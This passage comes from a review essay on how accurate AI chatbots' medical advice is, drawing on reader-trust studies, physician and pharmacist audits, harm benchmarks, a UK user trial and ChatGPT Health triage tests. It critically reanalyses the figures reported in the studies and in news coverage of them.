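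The 44% came from physicians who knew the source of the answers, and blind grading would probably have given a lower figure. If, for illustration, only 20% of the answers were low-accuracy and readers still approved each group at the observed rates, about 19% of the answers they called valid would be low-accuracy. But if the stricter physicians put many acceptable answers in the low-accuracy group, readers who called those answers valid weren't missing errors. The 87% would then be a poor estimate of how often readers overlook errors, and readers may be better at spotting answers that are plainly wrong.

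### How a label changes trust

Lay readers also react to being told who wrote an answer, though they are poor at guessing the author. Shekar and colleagues asked 98 people whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. The participants were right about half the time, and they were as confident when wrong as when right.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people the same medical advice, which ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had edited and checked. They told some readers it came from a physician, some that it came from an AI, and some that it came from a physician working with AI. Readers rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed AI was involved, even alongside a physician. The differences were small, roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. In the second of two experiments,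 readers were also less willing to follow the advice if they believed AI was involved. However, about as many people saved a link to the supposed AI platform (18.5%) as to the supposed physicians' platform (19.3%).

The lower ratings that Reis and colleagues found don't show that labelling AI answers protects people from bad ones, because all the advice they used was accurate. The label reduced approval of right answers, and it would make approval more informative only if it reduced approval of wrong answers by a larger proportion. In Shekar and colleagues' labelling experiment, the labels had no significant effect on which answers readers called valid. Telling readers that a doctor had written a high-accuracy AI answer raised their trust in it from 4.10 to 4.55 out of 5, but made no significant difference for low-accuracy answers. Readers might give a doctor's name more credit when the advice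 is good, but only about a third of the 100 participants saw each label, so I would not rely much on this result.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults health advice labeled as coming from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some of it matched common expectations, such as going straight to an emergency room with chest discomfort. Some was accurate but surprising, such as treating acid reflux when the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Readers found the nurse more credible than either AI. They also found the expected advice more credible than the surprising advice, and this gap was sometimes larger than the nurse's advantage. It grew when the stakes were high. People who judge advice by whether it fits their beliefs will reject some correct answers and accept wrong ones that sound familiar.

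### Inaccurate advice that readers did distrust

Readers did much better in a survey reported in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). The 115 participants, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, read 15 short exchanges in which a chatbot answered someone with chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn or a feverish child. Ten of the replies were accurate and five were not. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the advice was accurate on a seven-point scale. Their trust in the inaccurate replies averaged about two points lower than in the accurate ones, after adjustment for age, gender, health literacy and past chatbot use, none of which was significantly related to trust.

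Participants still accepted some of the inaccurate advice, and how often depended on the complaint.

| Complaint | Agreed that the inaccurate reply was accurate | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | 36% | 42% |
| Chest pain | 27% | 42% |
| Rash | 22% | 58% |
| Child with high fever | 17% | 71% |
| Heartburn | 11% | 77% |

Overall, participants accepted 23% of the inaccurate replies and 75% of the accurate ones. If 44% of answers were inaccurate and readers approved answers at these rates, about 19% of the approved answers would be inaccurate, less than half the original share. With Shekar and colleagues' rates, the figure was 42%, barely below the original share.

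Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of error. Shekar and colleagues used GPT-3's answers as it wrote them, including many that were merely debatable. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI tool to write inaccurate replies on purpose, which may have made the errors easier to spot. They decided themselves which replies were accurate, and no clinician checked them. The questions differed too. Shekar and colleagues' readers had to call an answer valid or not valid, while Denecke and Gabarron's participants could choose a neutral point, and between 11% and 31% did so for each inaccurate reply. Denecke and Gabarron's participants also knew that the replies came from a chatbot.

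The order of the replies may also have helped participants spot the inaccurate ones. Every participant saw the same sequence, and if it followed the published numbering, each inaccurate reply came between two accurate replies to the same complaint. Participants could then compare it with the reply they had just read. They could also go back and change an earlier judgement. A person with chest pain who asks a chatbot once has no other reply to compare. Participants caught the last two inaccurate replies, on heartburn and fever, more often than the first three, perhaps because they had learned what to look for, or because more people know how to treat heartburn than a headache with disturbed vision.

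Denecke and Gabarron also varied how confidently the replies were worded and whether they carried a disclaimer. Participants tended to see the chatbot as confident even when the wording was tentative, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants would seek a second opinion. The researchers didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, so these results are only suggestive.

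### Physicians who check AI drafts

Ayers and colleagues proposed that chatbots draft replies to patients and physicians edit them. By 2025 more than 100 health systems were using generative AI to help clinicians with their messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The arrangement is safe only if physicians notice the errors. In a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether they do. They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review, edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained an error.

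- One had a typing error in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Medical Economics and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, agree on the main results. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%), and only one physician corrected all four. The average physician missed two-thirds of the errors. Medical Economics adds that seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least four edited each draft but left the error in. Only five of the 20 dealt with the child's ketoacidosis.

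On average, about 2.7 of the four errors would have reached patients. Assuming the physicians' edits introduced no new mistakes, 15% of the 18 messages would have contained an error, compared with 22% of the drafts. The physicians were therefore only slightly better at screening out errors than Shekar and colleagues' lay readers were with GPT-3's answers, even though the physicians had the training to recognise all four errors.

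Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. PcMED Project reports that 70% considered them accurate, which was true of most of them, since 14 of the 18 had no error. Biro and colleagues suggest that this accuracy may be part of the problem, because people check less carefully when a tool is usually right. If so, a better model would produce fewer errors, but physicians would miss a larger share of them.

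The test was small, with only twenty physicians and four errors, and physicians may be less careful when answering fictional messages than when writing to patients they know. They also seem less willing to use the drafts in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes low uptake in live trials and clinicians editing nearly every draft before sending it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports overall use of 19.4% by 75 health professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply, so an unused draft wasn't necessarily a bad one.

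## Medical answers checked by physicians and pharmacists

The share of bad answers among the medical answers readers accept depends partly on how often the chatbot is wrong overall. The best evidence on that error rate comes from audits by physicians and pharmacists. Published rates range from nearly zero to over 90%, partly because researchers design their audits so differently. None of the main audits described here asked patients or other ordinary readers to rate the answers.

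### How researchers build an audit

The choice of questions matters a great deal. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, searched the question site Quora for rosacea, a chronic skin condition of the face, screened the first 200 results and kept 20. Pornwattanakavee, Leelakanok and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, took four drug questions from each of 19 categories, which gives rare subjects as much weight as common ones. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* used 70 consecutive queries from health professionals to a drug information centre in Hannover, which preserved the mix of questions the centre received.

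A medical exam question contains all the necessary facts and has one right answer, as Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. A patient, by contrast, is more likely to ask "Why is my stomach swollen and hard?"

Studies also differ in the standard their graders use. For *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, Yau, Saadat and colleagues (2024) had a resident physician use trusted medical references to write model answers to ten emergency questions. Draelos and colleagues instead asked their physicians whether each reply was as good as the answer a board-certified specialist would write. A written standard is easier for others to check, but it can lead graders to mark down a sound answer that takes a different approach.

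The error rate can depend almost entirely on how serious a fault must be to count. *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses* graded 90 answers about sedation for medical procedures and found a minor fault, typically an overgeneralised or incomplete statement, in 84 of them, a moderate fault in two and a major, clinically misleading fault in none. The error rate is 96% if every fault counts, 2% if only moderate and major ones do, and zero if only major ones do.

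Studies also differ in how many graders they use and how they handle disagreement. Uçar and colleagues had one dermatologist judge accuracy. Yau and colleagues had five emergency physicians grade all 40 answers collected from four free chatbots in November 2023. The physicians' agreement was only moderate (0.486, where 1 is perfect), and the researchers counted every physician's verdict instead of settling on one grade per answer.

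This matters for the figure in the abstract, which reports dangerous information in "5% to 35% of responses". The 5% is for the question about a bad cold, and the 35% is for the questions about a sore throat and back pain. But each question had only four answers, so a share of answers could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The 5% must be one verdict out of 20, so one physician objected to one answer about colds. The 35% is seven verdicts out of 20. Most of the physicians might have thought the same two answers were dangerous, or the objections might have been scattered across all four.

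Chatbots also change within months, so an audit that doesn't identify the model is hard to use later. The *CHART Checklist*, which lists what researchers should report when they evaluate chatbots' health advice, therefore includes each model's name, version, and date of release or last update, along with the source of the prompts.

### Questions that patients ask

Draelos and colleagues wanted questions that ordinary people type, so they used 222 that a search engine had suggested to its users. These were all requests for advice on diagnosis or treatment in internal medicine, children's health or women's health. Between September and December 2024, two of the researchers pasted each question into the public websites of four chatbots, with no further instructions. Fifteen licensed physicians graded the 888 replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

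| Chatbot | Problematic answers (of 222) | Mean quality score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 (21.6%) | 4.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61 (27.5%) | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o | 70 (31.5%) | 3.75 |
| Llama 3.1 (3.0 for 15 answers) | 96 (43.2%) | 3.38 |

Only the differences between Llama and Claude and between Llama and Gemini were statistically significant. Physicians found fault with more than one in five of Claude's answers, even though it averaged 4 out of 5.

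Physicians could mark an answer as problematic because it was false, unsafe, badly written, missing critical information, or lacking a question that the chatbot should have asked first. Failing to ask was the most common fault. The chatbots nearly always answered without asking anything, and the physicians marked this as a fault only if it made the answer worse. Depending on the chatbot, 18% to 22% of answers lacked critical information.

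Unsafe answers, which could harm a patient who acted on them, made up 5.0% of Claude's replies, 13.1% of Llama's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's. Gemini told a mother with herpes that she could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast, which could infect the child. GPT-4o suggested water or diluted fruit juice for a constipated baby, although babies under six months shouldn't have water. Its answer on how to recognise heartburn listed signs that could falsely reassure someone having a heart attack.

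Some of the objections were stricter. When a parent asked what to do about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o gave advice about a penny. The physician objected that the chatbot should have checked whether the child might have swallowed a button battery, which can kill. It is reasonable to expect a doctor to check this, but failing to do so makes the answer incomplete rather than false.

Poor writing was the least common fault. Most of the problematic answers were clear and orderly, so a parent reading the advice about water would not spot the danger to a young baby without already knowing about it.

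One physician graded all four answers to each question. This makes the comparison between chatbots fair, but the rates in the table depend on how strict each physician was. The physicians accepted all four answers to 80 questions and rejected all four to nine. If faults had occurred independently across the chatbots, we would expect about 49 and two. Some questions may be hard for every chatbot, or some physicians may have been stricter, and we can't separate these effects using the study's data.

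Draelos and colleagues estimate that chatbots give Americans at least two million unsafe medical answers each month. They base this on 43 million patients asking chatbots medical questions at least monthly and on the lowest rate of unsafe answers they found, which was 5%. They acknowledge that the estimate is limited because it treats search-engine questions as typical of what people ask chatbots and applies rates from late 2024 to everyone. They also suppose that physicians give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, but they had no physicians' answers to compare.

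We can estimate what share of the answers lay readers accept are problematic by combining these rates with the acceptance rates from the reader studies. If lay readers accepted good and bad answers as often as Shekar and colleagues' readers did, the share would range from 20% for Claude to 41% for Llama. At the acceptance rates in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, where the errors were deliberate and probably easier to see, the figures would be 8% and 19%. These estimates are only a rough guide, because the readers in those studies saw different answers and "problematic" is broader than "wrong".

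### Questions that invite a wrong answer

The audit behind many headlines in April 2026 was much harsher. In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, Tiller and colleagues (2026) put 50 prompts to five chatbots in February 2025, with ten prompts each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the models were Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which was by then more than two years old.

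Two experts in each field graded the 250 answers. The publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay person towards ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance. The experts also looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. They graded 49 answers (19.6%) as highly problematic, 75 (30%) as somewhat problematic and 126 as not problematic. HealthDay, a health news service, describes the "somewhat" group as answers that lacked full context and the "highly" group as inaccurate or misleading. The often-quoted half of answers rated problematic therefore includes many with nothing false in them.

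The researchers also designed the prompts, which resembled common health questions and familiar misinformation, to push chatbots towards bad advice. They concede that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are. Tiller told NBC News that "a lot of people are asking exactly those questions", and that somebody who believes in raw milk will phrase a search accordingly. The audit is a fair test of what such a person would read, but it can't show how often chatbots mislead the public as a whole, because nobody knows what share of health questions are loaded in this way.

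Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, while closed prompts, which often had one correct answer, produced nine. A list gives a chatbot several chances to include something bad, and one bad item can lower the grade for the whole answer. Most of the questions that Draelos and colleagues collected were also open-ended, so Tiller's results on open-ended prompts may better reflect what users get than the results on closed ones.

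The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Average scores ranged from −2.57 for vaccines to +4.35 for nutrition, with higher scores meaning worse performance, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a report on the audit by the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP. People may act on nutrition and sports advice without seeing a doctor.

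The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only two of the 250 prompts. Both refusals came from Meta AI, about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. When the researchers asked for references, the median list was only 40% complete and no chatbot produced a fully accurate one, so readers would often have been unable to check an answer through its sources.

Overall quality didn't differ significantly between the chatbots, although Grok gave more highly problematic answers than chance would predict. BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic. That can hardly be right, because only 49 answers from all five chatbots were rated highly problematic, which would leave an average of five for each of the other four. A gap that large would have produced a significant difference in overall quality. The 58% probably includes Grok's somewhat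 problematic answers as well.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) made a different error when it reported that one in five of the wrong answers were dangerous. Dangerous answers made up one in five of all the answers and two in five of the 124 problematic ones. The newspaper covered the audit together with a study from the same month by a team at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and took both as reasons to be sceptical of chatbots as a first source for health questions.

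### Drug questions and pharmacists' checks

In 2023, pharmacists at Long Island University gave the free version of ChatGPT 39 questions that their drug information service had received, and judged ten of the answers satisfactory. The others were wrong, incomplete or did not address the question. One answer was that no interactions had been reported between the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid and the blood pressure medicine verapamil, although taking them together can lower blood pressure too far.

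In a better-known audit of drug answers, *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, Andrikyan and colleagues (2024) asked Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Copilot, ten questions about each of 50 widely prescribed drugs. The 500 answers were mostly accurate, but news reports focused on the finding that 22% of answers could lead to death or severe harm and 42% to mild or moderate harm.

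Those percentages come from 20 answers that the researchers picked because they were inaccurate, incomplete or possibly dangerous. Seven experts in medication safety judged them. If none of the other 480 answers could cause severe harm, the rate for all 500 would be just under 1%. The true rate may be higher, since the experts didn't judge the rest, but the 22% applies only to the worst answers the researchers could find.

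*Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study from Hannover, tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 70 harder queries, nearly all about a particular patient. More than half involved drugs that strengthen or weaken each other's effects. A senior physician had approved the centre's own answers before they went out. Three physicians with one, four and 23 years of experience graded both sets without knowing which was which, and all three rated the centre's answers higher for quality of information. The least experienced gave the centre's answers a median of 5 out of 5 and ChatGPT's a median of 2.

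The same chatbot had done very well in exams. The Hannover paper cites a score of 94.7% on the pharmacology questions in the second German state medical examination. *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, which covers newer models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, reports 83% to 86% correct answers on 240 hospital-pharmacy exam questions. Results vary more on questions from practice. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a 2026 review, describes one test in which ChatGPT matched a drug information centre only 50% of the time, and another in which GPT-4 agreed with a standard drug reference on 81% of safety classifications for patients with kidney disease.

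Writing a full prescription is harder still, because every part has to be right. *Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots’ performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition* compared chatbots' intravenous feeding plans for simulated critically ill adults with pharmacists' plans. The chatbots were reasonably good on energy, protein and fat, and much worse on electrolytes and micronutrients. Every chatbot plan had at least one significant safety issue, and nearly a quarter had a critical one. The researchers also report that about 10% of the plans were acceptable without changes, which is hard to reconcile with every plan having a significant safety issue.

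By contrast, Copilot and Gemini answered simple patient questions about cancer tablets with high accuracy, according to *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*. The questions came from standardised fact sheets, and accuracy was high for both common and recently approved drugs. However, the answers were only moderately complete and were hard to read. The researchers asked each question three times, and Gemini sometimes refused to answer on one or more attempts.

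### Audits that found few errors

Some audits have found low error rates, and one found fewer errors in chatbots' answers than in human experts'. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* graded answers from both to questions about weight-loss surgery. It counted an answer as incorrect if it was inaccurate, lacked key information or was potentially harmful. By that rule, 5.4% of the chatbots' answers (32) and 17.3% of the experts' (111) were incorrect. Potentially harmful or misleading answers made up 2.7% of the chatbots' answers and 9.8% of the experts'.

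None of the answers from ChatGPT 3.5 or GPT-4 was incorrect, while 12.5% of Llama's were. The human rate may partly reflect brevity, since experts who answer briefly lose marks under a rule that penalises missing information. Still, the comparison shows why an error rate should be reported alongside a human one. The 5% of answers that Draelos and colleagues found unsafe would look different if physicians had done no better on the same one-line questions.

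More recent chatbots also did fairly well on a narrow subject, injuries to the wrist's cartilage and ligaments, in *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*. Eight of 44 answers (18%) had at least one inaccurate or misleading statement, four each from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity, a search chatbot, had none, and no answer from any chatbot met the researchers' criterion for potentially harmful advice. But each chatbot answered only 11 questions, and one that was wrong a fifth of the time would still have about a 1 in 12 chance of answering all 11 without an error.

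Rankings don't carry over well from one audit to another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in Draelos and colleagues' audit of late 2024. A year later, a dermatologist in Uçar and colleagues' study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly lower accuracy scores on rosacea than ChatGPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2. The models, subjects and graders were all different, and Uçar and colleagues left web search off. Their accuracy scale also counted completeness and didn't give the share of answers that were wrong, so we can't tell how many of Claude's replies would have misled a patient.

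In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, researchers graded 290 answers from five chatbots to questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. The information was broadly useful, but all five chatbots produced some potentially harmful content. The researchers think the main difficulty is recognising when an everyday diet question raises a clinical safety concern, for example because the person asking belongs to a vulnerable group.

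Grading answers only for false statements can also miss a change for the worse. *Evaluation of ChatGPT’s reliability in answering questions about short stature* reports that ChatGPT made few errors on questions about children's growth, and that its answers improved after OpenAI updated the model. But over the same period, it recommended seeing a professional much less often.

### Harm from what an answer leaves out

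Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that counts such omissions. It uses 100 real teaching-hospital cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. Unlike textbook cases, these had missing context and distracting details. Physicians made ten variants of each case, which gives 1,100 tasks.

For each case the researchers listed the actions a physician might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic, for a total of 4,249 actions. Three board-certified physicians rated how far each action's benefit outweighed its harm, on a scale that also covers how severely a patient could suffer if the treating physician omitted an appropriate action or took an inappropriate one. The raters' scores for clearly appropriate and inappropriate actions were within two points of each other 95.5% of the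 time. A chatbot's recommendations can then be scored against the list, with an error of commission for each inappropriate action it recommends and an error of omission for each appropriate one it leaves out.

Following the recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues found that if the physician did nothing, severe harm was possible in 37% of cases. Compared with inaction, the worst model reduced the risk by only about a third, and the best by over 90%.

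Clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering made the fewest severe errors. General chatbots improved when the prompt encouraged complete recommendations, so they must have been able to supply some of the advice they had left out. But the clinical tools did worse with the same kind of prompt. All the models also did worse when physicians changed details that shouldn't affect the recommendations.

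The list of actions in NOHARM may tilt the result towards omissions, because a missing action on the list is easy to detect, whereas a harmful recommendation that nobody thought to list might escape. Draelos and colleagues make a related objection to HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, which penalises unsafe advice only if a clinician had written down that advice beforehand. No list can include every kind of bad advice. Wu and colleagues' list is long, at over 40 actions per case, so this probably doesn't explain most of the 80%. Results may also differ in the products people actually use. When the researchers typed some of the cases into clinical products by hand, the results were worse than in automated testing wherever they could compare the two, though they ran the tests at somewhat different times.

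*IatroBench* (2026), another benchmark, rates the harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4, and its scores vary with the kind of situation as well as the model. In ten scenarios from the "golden hour", when fast emergency treatment matters most, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 and scored 0 in five. In nine scenarios on harm reduction, which means making a risky behaviour safer for people who won't stop it, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8 and once scored the maximum of 4. Llama 4 scored at least 2 in all 19 scenarios. Most of the benchmark's scores rest on a single response per model, so small differences mean little. The researchers left seven entries for GPT-5.2 blank because it gave no response, although a person asking for help would have received no advice.

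The omissions in NOHARM would be hard for a patient to notice, because nothing on the page is wrong. Wu and colleagues tested whether physicians would fill the gaps. They had 101 American generalist physicians each write management plans for six of the cases, two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI, and the gain was larger among physicians who used it.

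But the physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and those who used it exchanged only 1.8 messages with it on average. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had added the suggestions they left out, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians and the AI. In the simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients, the problem was instead that physicians let wrong statements through.

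## What happens when people act on medical answers

Graded answers and reader surveys don't measure whether people decide to stay in bed, book an appointment or call an ambulance. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested that decision in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults living in the UK. The participants only imagined being ill, but the trial is still much closer to real use than an audit.

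### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024.

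Participants using a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot groups combined. The course of action matters more to a patient, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group on it. About 43% of all responses on the course of action were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

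The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same two questions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

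News reports tended to contrast the models' 95% success rate at identifying conditions with the participants' one in three. The gap is partly due to the scoring, which required only one match and so favored longer lists. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The models also often recommended the wrong course of action, so even someone who followed their advice exactly could have gone to the wrong place for care.

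### Where the right answer got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when working alone and 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Fewer than 35% of participants' final answers included one. The larger of the two drops came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

The earlier loss came partly from people leaving out information or asking narrow questions. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, and in 16 the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users added symptoms later. One person with a gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some people asked questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot could suggest.

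The models made mistakes too. In two of the conversations, the chatbot began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In another, it recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line to the same person. Two users given the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly told the one who also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly to seek emergency care, but it told the other to lie down in a dark room. The sudden onset was an important clue, but the other symptoms hardly justified staying at home.

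The later loss came when participants chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots offered 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct. Participants could also list their own ideas, but if every listed condition had come from the chatbot, they would have kept wrong suggestions about four-fifths as often as right ones. By this rough estimate, they filtered suggestions only slightly better than Shekar and colleagues' readers filtered GPT-3's answers.

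Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. The models usually passed on related questions from medical licensing exams, and in several cases they scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, also did better than the real participants, identifying relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases. The scenarios in which conditions were hard for simulated patients to identify were not the ones that were hard for real people.

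The trial's main weakness in 2026 is that it tested models from 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company had since corrected some of the problems in the older version (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). That may well be true of advice on where to seek care, where the models had plenty of room to improve. It's less clear that more knowledge would help with naming conditions, because the 2024 models already had nearly all they needed. To improve there, a newer chatbot would have to get more information from its users, for instance by asking better questions.

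### Trust and recommendations beside the outcome

After the task, participants said how confident they were. They were more confident when they were right. But those who used GPT-4o were about as confident as the control group, even though they had named fewer relevant conditions.

GPT-4o's users were also significantly more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, while users of the other two chatbots were not. This is the closest the trial comes to comparing user satisfaction with checked results, and for GPT-4o, the most popular model, a favorable rating accompanied an unfavorable result. But participants hadn't yet learned the right answers when they gave their ratings, and the control group was rating chatbots it hadn't just used. Two users seem to have relied on the chatbot's manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

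Stated trust is also an imperfect guide to what people do. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) measured both in a study of 385 people, *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. Participants read a scenario, decided how urgently to seek care, saw advice from OpenAI's o3 model and decided again. If the advice differed from the first decision, switching to it counted as reliance. The researchers' questionnaire about the specific advice tracked reliance more closely than existing scales of general trust in technology. This measure of reliance doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones, but adding a check on the advice would directly give the approval rates for right and wrong answers.

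### ChatGPT Health and the emergency cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for the public, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began testing its *triage*, meaning its advice on how urgently a person needs care. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with symptoms only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran all 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

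- A, stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B, get a medical appointment in the coming weeks
- C, be seen in the next day or two
- D, leave for an emergency department immediately

Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide the correct answers. When only one letter was correct, ChatGPT Health did well on the middle categories (93% for B and 77% for C) and poorly on the others. It told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. It *under-triaged* 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than they needed.

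The 52% error rate is 33 of 64 answers, all about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, with two versions of each. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other five were answers to the ketoacidosis version with laboratory results, where ChatGPT Health recognised the condition but treated it as mild. It made no such errors in a separate set of 128 answers about textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis. The 52% is therefore a good reason for caution about emergencies that are still developing, but a poor estimate of the error rate for emergencies in general.

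Another finding depends less on the choice of letter. For a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt gave only symptoms, but in none when it added normal laboratory results. The banner appeared for only four of 14 versions of such scenarios.

### How far the answer format explains the failures

OpenAI's spokesperson said the test didn't represent how people actually use ChatGPT. Ramaswamy and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They argued that a fixed format makes scoring unambiguous, though it can't capture hedged advice. They also argued that real users would do worse because they leave out symptoms.

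In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object that the prompt required the chatbot to answer with a letter, told it to use only the information supplied, and forbade clarifying questions. In their first study, three models asked about an asthma case chose the letter for emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models answered correctly in both formats.

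Their second study, on the 60 original vignettes, came out differently. Six models answered each vignette in four formats.

| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer in prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer in prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

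Here, requiring the models to answer with a letter made them look safer. An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say the evidence doesn't support that in general. Some of the same researchers report in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) that the multiple-choice format helped some smaller open models and hurt another.

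The under-triaged prose answers were also less alarming than the 50% figure suggests. All of them recommended same-day care, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or the patient couldn't take one. The language models scoring the answers classified this advice as C. A physician on the team considered the sampled answers to the symptom-only emergencies safe and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once, though Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay. Three other physicians based the standard on guidelines, so one physician's opinion doesn't overturn it. But if C were acceptable for asthma, only the five ketoacidosis errors would remain.

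The objection is sound against using the 52% as a general rate, but the format alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's answers in the asthma case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. With the same prompt and letters, the six models they tested recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient with laboratory results in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of its 16 runs. The runs aren't perfectly matched, because the six models were tested on only one of the 16 variations, but ChatGPT Health chose C for that one too.

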